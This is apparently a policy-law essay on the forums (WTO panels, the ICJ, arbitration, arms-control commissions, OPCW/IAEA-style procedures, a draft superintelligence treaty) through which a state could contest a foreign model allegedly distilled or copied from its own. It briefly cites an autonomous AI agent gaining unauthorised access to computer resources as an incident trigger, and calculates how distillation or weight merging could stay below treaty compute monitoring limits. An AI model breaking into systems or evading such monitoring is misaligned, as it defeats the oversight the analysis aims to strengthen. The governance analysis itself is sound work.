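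State B could also allege discrimination if State A banned M2 but allowed the sale of a domestic model trained on the outputs of State B's models. State A would answer that it bans any model built through fraud, wherever it comes from. That defense would be hard to make under the House's distillation bill, which protects only American-owned models.

State A has defences that do not involve security. Both GATT and GATS permit measures necessary to enforce otherwise lawful rules against deceptive practices, which might include the use of false accounts. They also permit measures necessary to protect public morals. The United States used that defence, citing technology theft, for the tariffs it imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 after its investigation. In 2020 a panel accepted that a society's standards of right and wrong could include a norm against theft, but found that the United States had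 not explained how tariffs on the products it had chosen served that norm.

A ban on M2 would have a more direct connection, because M2 would be the product of the alleged theft. State A could therefore no longer avoid the question of derivation, and the panel would have to decide whether the firm had built M2 from M1, or at least whether State A had good grounds to say so.

### The security exceptions

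State A would probably also invoke national security. Article XXI of GATT, Article XIV *bis* of GATS and Article 73 of TRIPS contain nearly the same exception. Each lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to supplies for a military establishment or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause lets a member withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests. State A could use it to keep M1's weights from the panel, though it might then struggle to prove its case.

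The United States holds that the words "which it considers" govern the whole exception, so that each state alone judges whether the exception applies and a panel may only note that the state has invoked it. Panels have disagreed with this reading since Russia – Transit (2019), in which Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. That panel held that it could decide objectively whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes do not qualify unless they give rise to defence or public-order interests.

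The panel left Russia more freedom on the remaining questions. A state may generally define its essential security interests, as long as it acts in good faith and describes them well enough to be tested. Its measures need only be a plausible way to protect them. Russia met these tests because of the conflict with Ukraine since 2014, and it won the case.

Saudi Arabia met the conditions for the security exception only in part. It had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. Preventing beIN from hiring lawyers was a plausible part of a policy of ending contact with Qataris, but letting beoutQ go unpunished was not, because the piracy had no sensible connection to Saudi security and also harmed rights holders from other countries. State B could face the same objection if it cited tension with State A as a reason not to act against a firm that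 had stolen M1.

The US steel cases (2022) tested the security exception in a mainly economic dispute. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each challenged American tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. The United States argued that worldwide overproduction threatened the industries its defence relied on. The panels held that this was not an emergency in international relations and found against the United States, which rejected their authority to review the matter.

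If a panel followed these reports, a ban on M2 would be hard to defend as punishment for copying. Lost revenue is an economic harm, and keeping M2 out of State A would not make M1 secret again. State A would do better to argue that M2 endangers its own users, for instance because it could send government data abroad, and to ban it where that danger exists. State A would still have to show an emergency. The United States could cite the September advisory and the Chinese military's use of American models' outputs, while China would cite the two presidents' meetings and their agreement to hold a dialogue on AI. In another 2022 report, on American origin labels for goods from Hong Kong, the panel treated continuing cooperation as evidence that relations had not reached the required level of crisis.

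The clause on military supplies does not require an emergency. It fits a control on exporting M1 better than a ban on importing M2, since the exporting state can argue that the weights would reach the other side's armed forces.

### China's complaint over chip controls

On 12 December 2022, China requested WTO consultations over US restrictions on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (DS615). The US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists claims under the WTO's agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property. China's commerce ministry said the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*.

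The United States agreed to consult but maintained that the WTO was not the place to review national security decisions. The trade representative's page still listed the case as pending in early 2026, and China does not appear to have requested a panel. The complaint may still be useful to China, since filing it put China's objection on record with little effort.

If a panel treated M1's weights as goods, DS615 would be a fair template for a complaint about restrictions on them, because GATT's rule against import bans also covers export bans. It would be a poor template for a complaint that M1's developer is barred from selling access to customers in State B. GATS mainly protects foreign suppliers who want to enter a market, and it has no general rule against a state stopping its own companies from serving foreigners.

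### Appeals that nobody can hear

A losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case and now has none. The United States has blocked new appointments, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. According to the WTO's summary, the United States replied that it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

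Governments can still appeal, however, and members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore stop a report from becoming binding by appealing "into the void". Mail & Guardian, citing the head of the WTO's legal affairs division, reported 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. The United States appealed the steel reports this way, as well as the 2020 report on its China tariffs. In February 2026 it did the same with a report on its clean-energy tax credits, over China's protest, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. Saudi Arabia also appealed, and later settled with Qatar. Members adopted only one of the reports on the security exception discussed above, Russia – Transit.

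Many governments accept panel reports. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a "myth" that the system does not function, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* gave her figures in March: members had brought 22 cases in two years, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes. These figures are weak evidence about how a dispute over frontier AI between the United States and China would go, because the loser would have unusually strong reasons to appeal.

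The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) replaces the missing appeal for the governments that have joined it. They promise to take appeals against each other to arbitrators and to accept the award. The arrangement had 61 members in March 2026, including China and the EU. The United States is not among the members named in EFA News' *EU and Colombia are friends again thanks to French fries* (2026).

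The accusing state's membership would therefore matter a great deal. If a Chinese firm distilled a French model, the EU could pursue its complaint to a binding award, as it did in DS611. If the model were American, China could block a ruling against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, and the United States could do the same if China won a case over a ban on M2. The two governments could still agree to arbitrate a particular dispute, or promise beforehand not to appeal.

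A binding award does not guarantee quick compliance. Arbitrators ruled in 2022 that Colombia's duties on frozen fries from three EU countries were unlawful. A panel found Colombia's first attempt to comply inadequate in October 2025, and Colombia removed the duties only in March 2026. EFA News reports that this was the first dispute under the arrangement to reach compliance.

### Reform talks and AI complaints in 2026

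Members missed their own end-of-2024 deadline for restoring a working dispute system. In September 2026, Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no reported progress on dispute settlement reform since December 2024. The WTO (2026) lists four tracks for the wider reform talks in October, none of them on dispute settlement, which members have instead discussed in separate information sessions. The 27 October session covered ways of resolving disputes without litigation and the idea of making panel reports final. Final reports would end appeals into the void, but no one could then correct a panel that had misunderstood a lineage test.

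No government appears to have brought a WTO case over an AI model by early December 2026. The technology cases China brought to panels that year concerned Indian measures on batteries, electric vehicles, solar equipment and information technology goods. Ekovitrin reported in *Çin, AB’nin yeni ticaret ve teknoloji düzenlemelerini DTÖ’ye şikayet etti* that China had also objected to the EU's draft cybersecurity rules in the WTO's services council, where a member can complain without starting a dispute. Chen and Li reported China's threat to retaliate over distillation but mentioned no plan for a WTO complaint.

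## International courts, arbitration and bilateral commissions

State A needs a forum other than the WTO to claim that State B's intelligence service violated its sovereignty by copying M1. The obvious choice is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the main court of the United Nations. Only states can be parties there, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) notes that every party to a case must consent.

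### How states consent to the Court

Two states can sign a special agreement to send a particular dispute to the International Court of Justice, or they can consent in advance by joining a treaty with a clause that refers disputes about that treaty to the Court. A state can also make a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made one. In February 2026, Iceland became the 75th state to make such a declaration, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026).

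State A can also file a case first and invite State B to accept it, as Djibouti successfully did with France in 2006. But the Court does not list the case until State B agrees, so the case cannot proceed if State B refuses.

The table draws on the declarations collected in United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

| State | General declaration | Detail that matters for M2 |
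|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended | Gave notice in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case |
| China | None | In 1972 Beijing disowned the declaration that the previous government made in 1946 |
| Russia | None | Can still consent by treaty or special agreement |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries and requires six months' written notice |
| EU members | 23 of 27 (not Croatia, Czechia, France or Slovenia) | Exclusions vary; Greece excludes measures to protect its national security |

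Japan and Germany could therefore probably sue each other over a derived model, while the United States and China could not. Exclusions can defeat a claim even when both states have made declarations. An accused state may rely on the claimant's exclusions as well as its own, so if Greece sued Germany, Germany could invoke Greece's exclusion by arguing that M2 was a national security measure. Britain can change its exclusions with immediate effect, so the six months' notice that a claimant must give it leaves it time to exclude disputes about AI.

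The leaked copy raises a further problem if it came from a third country, State C. In the Monetary Gold case (1954), the Court refused to decide a claim that would have required it to judge the conduct of a state that had not consented to its jurisdiction. Unless State C consented, the Court likewise could not hold State B responsible for M2 if it first had to find that State C had unlawfully leaked M1.

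### Treaties that might reach M2

A claim under TRIPS belongs at the WTO, but TRIPS partly overlaps with an older treaty, the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property. The convention requires its members to provide effective protection against unfair competition, which it defines as competition "contrary to honest practices", and it lets one member take another to the ICJ. No state appears to have used the ICJ clause, and China opted out of it when joining the convention.

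The UN's 2000 convention against organised crime could cover a gang that stole M1's weights for money. It also has a clause that allows disputes to go to the Court, but both the United States and China opted out of that clause. The UN convention against cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, requires its members to criminalise unauthorised access to computer systems. It does not appear to have the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force, and its members could also opt out of the Court's jurisdiction.

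The United States is more exposed to the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with its allies. Its old commercial treaties with countries including Italy, Germany and Japan allow disputes to go to the Court, and the ELSI case was brought under the treaty with Italy. These treaties protect the property of each country's nationals in the other's territory. If a German firm had a stolen copy of M1 on its servers, Washington could argue that the copy was still the American developer's property. Germany would reply that the developer still has M1 and has lost only its secrecy.

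No treaty in force appears to give the Court jurisdiction over a dispute about M2 between the United States and China. The two governments would have to sign a special agreement after the dispute arose, when one of them would probably expect to lose.

### What provisional measures could do

If State A does have a basis for jurisdiction, it can ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that the Court makes before it decides the case. The Court grants them on these conditions:

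- it appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction
- the rights that the claimant asserts are at least plausible
- the measures would protect those rights
- there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment

The closest precedent is Timor-Leste v. Australia. In December 2013 Australian agents raided the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in an arbitration against Australia, and took documents and electronic data. Timor-Leste sued at the International Court of Justice, relying on both countries' general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Australia promised to keep the material away from officials working on the dispute, but the Court thought some risk of disclosure remained and that a disclosure might be impossible to undo. In March 2014 it ordered Australia to seal the material and not to use it against Timor-Leste. Australia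 returned the documents the next year, and Timor-Leste dropped the case.

State A could ask for similar orders on M1. These would require State B to stop the firm from publishing or copying M2's weights or training further models from them, and to preserve the training records. The risk of irreparable harm is easy to show if the firm has announced a release date, but much harder after the release, because an order can't retrieve files that people have already downloaded. Lost revenue would not count as irreparable harm, since State B could pay for it later.

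State A would have the most trouble showing a plausible right. Timor-Leste was protecting its own confidential communications with its lawyers, whereas M1 belongs to a company. A right against ordinary distillation would be even harder to show.

A quick order is also worth little if the other side ignores it. In 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national. The Court ordered a stay the next day, and Arizona executed him anyway. The Court did not confirm that its provisional measures are binding until its 2001 judgment in the same case.

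Since February 2026 the Court's rules have expressly allowed it to demand reports on how a state has carried out provisional measures, according to *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026). The Court can publish these reports after consulting the parties. In Völkerrechtsblog's view, the change may encourage the Court to order reports more often. Publication would put pressure on State B, but State A might object if a report described M1 in detail.

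### Arbitration by agreement

States that do not want to go to the Court can agree to arbitrate instead. They choose the arbitrators, write the question and accept the award as binding. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026) provides staff and rules for such cases. It administered 251 cases in 2025, though most of its cases involve a private party. It has 127 member states, including the United States and China, but membership does not commit a state to arbitrate any dispute.

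Arbitrators need not be lawyers. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan requires its arbitral tribunals to include an engineer. In the Kishenganga case, over an Indian hydroelectric project, a hydrologist sat with six lawyers. A tribunal for M2 could include a machine-learning researcher, which would help if the result depended on a lineage test.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's general rules keep hearings private unless the parties agree otherwise. Its 2011 rules for disputes about outer space also let a tribunal appoint a "confidentiality adviser". This expert examines a party's secret material and answers specific questions about it, without showing the material to the other party or the arbitrators. The adviser could compare the weights of M1 and M2 and report only how closely they matched. Both states would have to trust one person, or a small team, with two very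 valuable files. ICJ hearings, by contrast, are normally public, and each party sees the evidence the other relies on.

An award does little good if the losing state never meant to accept it. China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea under a treaty both had joined, and it rejected the 2016 award as void.

Hostile governments sometimes agree to arbitrate when both have something to gain. In 1981 the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal as part of the deal that freed the American embassy hostages. Iran recovered frozen assets, and $1 billion of them went into an account to pay successful American claimants. The United States could make a similar offer to China, for example by suspending a sanction on the accused firm if China agreed to arbitrate. China would have less reason to accept if it expected the sanction to lapse anyway.

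### Commissions without a judge

Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, left complaints to joint commissions, where officials from the two sides met in private and neither side could outvote the other. The treaties behind the three main commissions have all ended, New START most recently in February 2026.

The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with the 1972 treaties on missile defences and offensive missiles. In 1973 the United States complained about new Soviet silos that might have held more missiles than the Soviet Union was allowed. Soviet officials said the silos were hardened launch-control centres. Further American intelligence supported this explanation, and Washington closed the matter in early 1977.

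The commission could not settle a complaint about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the United States detected in 1983. The treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was deep in Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev's government had decided to improve relations.

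The Special Verification Commission served the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk wanted to X-ray containers to check that they held a permitted missile and not a similar banned one. The Soviets worried that the images would reveal too much about the permitted missile. The commission agreed on procedures in December 1989, and after another dispute at the factory gate, the two sides resolved their remaining differences in 1990.

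The same commission failed to resolve a dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States accused Russia of testing beyond the permitted range. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and it withheld details to protect its intelligence sources. Russia said that the accusation was too vague to answer, and later that the missile's range was legal. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

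New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission settled technical questions, such as how the United States and Russia would exchange data from missile test flights, but it did not resolve Russia's complaint about converted US weapons. Russia said the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes in ways that Russia could not confirm were irreversible. In November 2022 Russia called off a commission meeting in Cairo days before it was due to start, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty.

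A complaint about M2 could resemble either the silo dispute or the 9M729 dispute. If the firm is innocent, State B can show the firm's training records to State A's officials without opening them to the public or a court. But if the accusation depends on intelligence that State A will not share, State B can deny it indefinitely. Satellites helped the two Cold War powers check each other's explanations about silos and radars, though they cannot show how a firm trained a model.

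### The appeal procedure in the 2020 trade deal

The trade deal that the United States and China signed in January 2020 already includes a bilateral dispute procedure. The deal covers trade secrets, so a complaint about stolen weights would fit it better than one about distillation. The complaining government files an "appeal" with the other's designated office. If officials can't resolve it within 21 days, it goes to deputy ministers, and after 45 days to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. The appeal stays confidential unless both governments agree otherwise.

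If the two governments still disagree, the complainant may suspend one of its obligations or take another proportionate measure. The other government may not retaliate if it accepts that the complainant acted in good faith; otherwise, its remedy is to withdraw from the deal. In effect, the complainant judges its own complaint, so the procedure is fast but the result has little authority with anyone else. The United States does not appear to have used the procedure over distillation. In October 2025 it opened its own investigation into whether China had complied with the deal.

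### Complaints and the US–China AI dialogue

Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times (2026) expected AI risk and intellectual property to top the agenda. The dialogue that the US and Chinese presidents agreed on covers AI risk. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, exchange practices for testing advanced models and keep humans in control, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026) and Mint (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*). An incident channel would let either government promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Neither account mentions complaints about how a firm built a model.

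The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly add such a function. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account also covered safety risks and human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

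A theft might still qualify as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, the consultant who had warned about retaliation, said one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer resources in either country. If an agent run by State B's firm broke into M1's servers, State B might have to warn State A. Querying M1 through thousands of false accounts would probably not qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

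The two countries' new Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, is no substitute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found that it appears limited to "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out AI and export controls. As the Chengdu talks showed, Washington can complain without a special channel, but it lacks a deadline for an answer and a team of technical staff on each side who can examine one. Triolo thought that the incident channel would need such staff and that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Technical staff and protection of sensitive information would be just as necessary for complaints.

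### Choosing between speed, secrecy and a binding result

The past cases give some idea of how long each procedure takes.

| Procedure | Time taken | Secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ provisional measures (Timor-Leste v. Australia) | 11 weeks to the order | Public hearing | Binding until the case ends |
| Arbitration (Kishenganga) | 16 months to an interim order, 43 to the final award | As the parties agree | Binding |
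| Joint commission (Soviet silos) | About four years | Private | Only what both sides accept |
| 2020 US–China trade deal | Reaches ministers after 45 days | Confidential | Complainant may act alone |

State A's best choice depends on what it could still lose. If the firm is about to publish M2's weights, a binding order within weeks is worth the publicity, provided State B has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. If M2 is already public, State A gains little from acting quickly and may prefer arbitration, which can establish who was responsible without exposing M1.

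The United States has no such choice against China unless Beijing gives new consent. It can complain privately and hope for cooperation, or impose sanctions and accept that much of the world will see the finding as America's own. Talks give the firm time to delete its training records, so State A should begin by asking State B to have the firm preserve those records and M2's weights. State B can do this without admitting anything.

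## The compliance procedure of a treaty organization

Unlike private talks, a treaty organization could give State A's complaint a deadline and technical staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handle accusations between their members, and either can take a serious case to the UN Security Council.

No organization appeared to have such powers over AI in early December 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets up a conference of its parties, which can help them settle disputes amicably but cannot penalize anyone. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither hears complaints. State A would need a new treaty, whose drafters could borrow from chemical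 and nuclear arms control.

### A complaint about M2 under the chemical weapons rules

If a treaty forbade unlawful derivation and copied the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, State A would first ask State B for clarification. State B would have 10 days to provide enough information to answer the concern, along with an explanation of how that information resolves it. Neither a bare denial nor a statement like Moonshot's about Kimi K3's new architecture would meet this requirement.

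State A could also send its question through the organization's Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. State B would again have 10 days to answer. If State A finds the answer inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General, who heads the staff, set up a group of experts. They may come from outside the organization if it lacks suitable people, as it probably would for a lineage test. If the experts had both files, they could compare M1 with M2. They could also study the access logs and any training records State B had supplied. This step gives them no right to enter the firm's premises, and their report has no deadline.

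The experts report facts, and the Council decides what to do about them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the Council has 41 members and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all members, or 28 votes. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. State B may vote on its own case if it has a seat, but it cannot block a decision alone. If it has no seat, it may still take part in a special session on the complaint.

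The Council can ask State B to correct the problem by a set date, for example by making the firm stop using M1. If State B ignores the request, the Council can recommend that the Conference, where every member has a vote, suspend State B's rights under the treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII* allows. If State B's conduct seriously damages the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures such as sanctions. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Conference cannot expel State B, which therefore remains bound by the treaty.

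State A can request a special session of the Conference if the Council has not resolved its concern within 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent. The request needs the support of a third of the members, and the session must normally open within 30 days. M2 could therefore come before all the members about three months after State A went to the Council. By comparison, the EU's patent complaint against China at the WTO took more than three years.

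The two states might also agree on the facts but disagree about what the treaty means. State B could admit that the firm averaged a leaked copy of M1 into its own model, but argue that the treaty's definition of a derivative does not cover merging. For such disputes, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV* provides for negotiation or, if both states agree, a case at the International Court of Justice. The Council can offer to mediate. It can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorizes it to. This would not require State B's consent, but the opinion would not be binding.

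### Syria and the power to assign blame

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Chemical attacks continued during its civil war. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria in February 2017. On 24 October Russia vetoed a renewal of the mechanism's mandate. Two days later the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia objected that the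 investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed two more attempts at renewal in November, which ended the mechanism.

The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24, in June 2018, to give the organization itself the power to assign blame. Its new team concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council acted on the team's report that July by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The decision would have failed if two of the members who voted for it had abstained.

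The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote, to sit on the Council and to hold office in the organization. It was the first such suspension, and it came four years after the attacks. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. The motion passed because the Conference requires two-thirds of the votes cast for or against and does not count abstentions. The Council's stricter rule requires two-thirds of all members. Under that rule, the motion would have needed the votes of 129 of the Conference's 193 members and would have failed.

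The suspension had little visible effect on President Assad's government, which still had not accounted fully for its chemical weapons when it fell in December 2024. A government that needs the organization's goodwill more than Syria did might respond differently. An AI organization could also suspend something more valuable than a vote, such as the right to buy advanced chips.

The split between facts and blame would matter most for M2 in the case of the leaked copy. Experts might confirm that M2 contains M1's weights without establishing who leaked them or whether State B knew. The treaty should therefore give its technical staff a permanent mandate to investigate who was responsible, so that State B's allies cannot end the investigation by refusing to renew the mandate.

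### Iran and the report to the Security Council

The IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its statute requires its 35-member Board of Governors to report non-compliance to the Security Council. Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, the Board may also report that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The Board can therefore act without proof of a weapons programme, by a simple majority of those voting.

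*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation or as a violation in itself. If the firm had deleted M2's training records, this would help State A, because an AI council could find State B in breach for failing to produce them without deciding whether M2 descends from M1. That finding would be easier to reach but would provide less information about the model.

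The same referral power had a different result in Iran's case. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December, with Russia and China voting for them rather than using their vetoes.

The Board made its next finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It cited Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Russia and China voted against. The Board said the agency's inability to give assurances about Iran's programme raised questions for the Security Council, but it did not formally report Iran to the Council, partly to leave room for diplomacy.

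Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote probably did not cause it, but Iran accused the agency of supplying a pretext. Iran suspended cooperation in July and inspectors left. The agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. A finding against State B could likewise end its cooperation, which might make the firm's records harder to get.

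UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a procedure that did not depend on the Board. A 2015 Security Council resolution had lifted them as part of a nuclear deal, but it let any remaining participant in the deal bring them back by reporting significant non-performance. Sanctions would resume after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure. Russia and China could not stop it with a veto, but they still dispute its legality.

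An AI treaty could reverse the vote in the same way, so that a technical report against State B would suspend its chip purchases after 30 days unless the council decided otherwise. The permanent members accepted the 2015 arrangement before anyone knew exactly how it would apply, and the members of an AI council would probably have to agree just as early.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) may contain the most detailed published text for an AI treaty organization. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop AI development from advancing toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that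 governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors must be in a declared, monitored facility. The treaty also restricts research that would make training much cheaper or help developers evade monitoring.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its proactive decisions would require consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and compile evidence. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General could change some technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

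Article XI contains the complaints procedure, which Scher and colleagues based partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. State A would notify State B, the Director-General and the council. State B would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days, half the time the convention allows. If this did not resolve the matter, State A could ask the council for help. The council could then have the technical body gather documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.

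If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make State B give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. These measures are stronger than those the OPCW can order, but the draft has no assembly of all members that State A could turn to if the council did nothing.

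### When the accused sits on the council

If State A is the United States and State B is China, the council would apparently need China's agreement to find China in violation, because the draft has no rule that makes an accused member step aside. Challenge inspections also require consensus, so China could block an inspection of the firm. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that vote.

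| Body | Votes needed to act against a state | Can the accused block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Executive Council | Two-thirds of all 41 members | No |
| OPCW Conference | Two-thirds of those voting | No |
| IAEA Board | Majority of those voting | No |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15, with no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
| Executive Council in the MIRI draft | Consensus | Yes, if it is a member |

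Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the nuclear agency's board, but its voting is much closer to the Security Council's. Even in the Security Council, the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, though not from votes on sanctions.

An older precedent on unanimity is the dispute between Britain and Turkey over the province of Mosul, which the League of Nations Council had to settle by unanimous decision in 1925. The Permanent Court of International Justice advised that the two parties could vote but that their votes should not count, because nobody should judge their own case. This rule does not work in a council of only the United States and China. If only China's vote is excluded, the United States decides alone, and if both votes are excluded, nobody decides.

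The council would therefore need members with no part in the dispute. The draft allows the council to expand, and if it had nine members, two of them parties to the dispute, it could decide by a vote of five of the other seven. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can act faster and, they think, reflects who holds power over AI. They have a point about power, since neither the United States nor China is likely to sign a treaty under which smaller states could order it to hand over its chips.

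A smaller change would let the technical body publish its factual findings without the council's approval. China could still block every penalty, but other governments would have an account of M2 that did not come from Washington. The Director-General would also need some protection, because the council can recall the holder of that post.

State A has another option under the draft. A party with credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take Protective Actions without asking the council first, though normally only after trying measures such as sanctions. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues regard this threat of force as central to making the agreement work. Between the two leading powers, it would mostly replace the judge or majority vote used elsewhere.

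A state outside the council would be in a much weaker position. If the United States and China agreed that France had broken the treaty, France would have no vote. It would have 5 days to answer the original complaint, but could join the council's discussion only if invited.

### What the draft would need to cover M2

The draft does not mention derivatives or distillation, and it restricts the sale of chips without restricting the transfer of weights. Some of its training limits would still apply to M2. M1 took about 10²⁶ operations to train, so it would have to predate the treaty, and the draft bans further training of such a model above 10²³ operations. With M1's 1 trillion parameters, the formula 6ND gives

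D = 10²³ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰,

or about 17 billion tokens. A firm that fine-tuned stolen weights on more data than that would break the treaty, whether or not anybody could prove the theft. Between 1.7 billion and 17 billion tokens, it would have to report its code and data beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Below 1.7 billion, it would need no approval.

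The limit on unmonitored chips would hinder the firm here. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and M1 takes up 2,000, so the firm could not load the whole model without compressing it.

Distillation is easier to hide. A student model with 10 billion parameters could train on about 170 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations. That is roughly 1,100 tokens from each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform that many operations, so the firm could do this on chips that nobody monitors. Merging would fall outside the limits, because a simple average of two files is probably not a "training run" under the draft's definition.

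The technical body could close part of the gap without an amendment. It keeps a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations may use no others. It could leave unauthorised distillation off the list, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Everything smaller would need new rules:

- a ban on acquiring or using the weights of a controlled model without permission, with a duty on governments to enforce it against firms
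- a definition of a derivative that depends on a model's ancestry and applies however little computation the firm added
- a separate rule on collecting a model's outputs
- a register of controlled models, so that State B cannot claim it did not know M1 was one

Where drafters put these rules would matter. Protective Actions are available for breaches of most of the treaty's main restrictions, and the draft presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. If copying M1 became one of those breaches, State A might claim a right to attack a data centre over a harmless coding assistant. Drafters could avoid this by putting the rules in a separate article that allows only the milder measures in Article XI.

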